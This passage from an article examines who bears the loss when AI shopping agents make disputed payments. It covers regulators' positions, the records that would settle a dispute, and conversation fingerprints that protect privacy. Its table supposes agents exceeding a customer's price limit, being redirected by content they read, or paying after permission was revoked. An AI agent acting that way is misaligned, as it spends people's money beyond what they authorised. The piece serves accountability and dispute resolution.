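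US authorities haven't agreed on an approach. Federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance throughout 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability terms were unfair. Digital Transactions cites earlier disputes over scams on Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts, as a reason to settle who is responsible before losses grow.

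### Records that would settle a dispute

According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. The six banks called for an audit trail to fill this gap. The records needed depend on what went wrong, and different companies are likely to hold them.

| What the customer alleges | The most useful record | Who probably has it |
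| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent exceeded a price limit | The mandate and the receipt | The wallet or agent company, and the shop |
| The agent misunderstood the request | The request in the customer's own words | The agent company |
| Somebody redirected the agent | A copy of what the agent read before it paid | The agent company |
| The shop was fake | The shop's offer and proof of its identity | The shop's payment company |
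| The agent continued after losing its permission | The time of revocation and of the payment | The agent company and the bank |

The same records would protect banks and shops from customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent. If a customer asked for red running shoes in size 42 for under $100 and received them, the record would show that the agent had followed the request.

Agent companies hold much of this evidence, but they are often not a party to the dispute between a customer and a bank. They may also be reluctant to produce a log that shows their own product failed. As a condition of access to its accounts, a bank could require agent companies to keep these records and release them when the customer asks.

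Full logs would expose a lot about customers, who may discuss their health or debts with the same agent that shops for them. Meta's plan to encrypt Muse's conversations would protect this information but leave Meta unable to supply it. The customer's device could keep the conversation instead, while the agent company stored a cryptographic fingerprint of it at the time of purchase. The customer could later reveal the relevant part, and the bank could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. Each message would need its own fingerprint so that the customer could keep the others private.

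Some records will still be missing, so the law also has to set out who bears the loss when nobody can prove what happened. Under the US Act, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. In the UK, a bank's record that someone used the customer's payment details isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. Banks therefore have a reason to want better records too, because a login from the customer's phone may no longer show that the customer wanted the payment.
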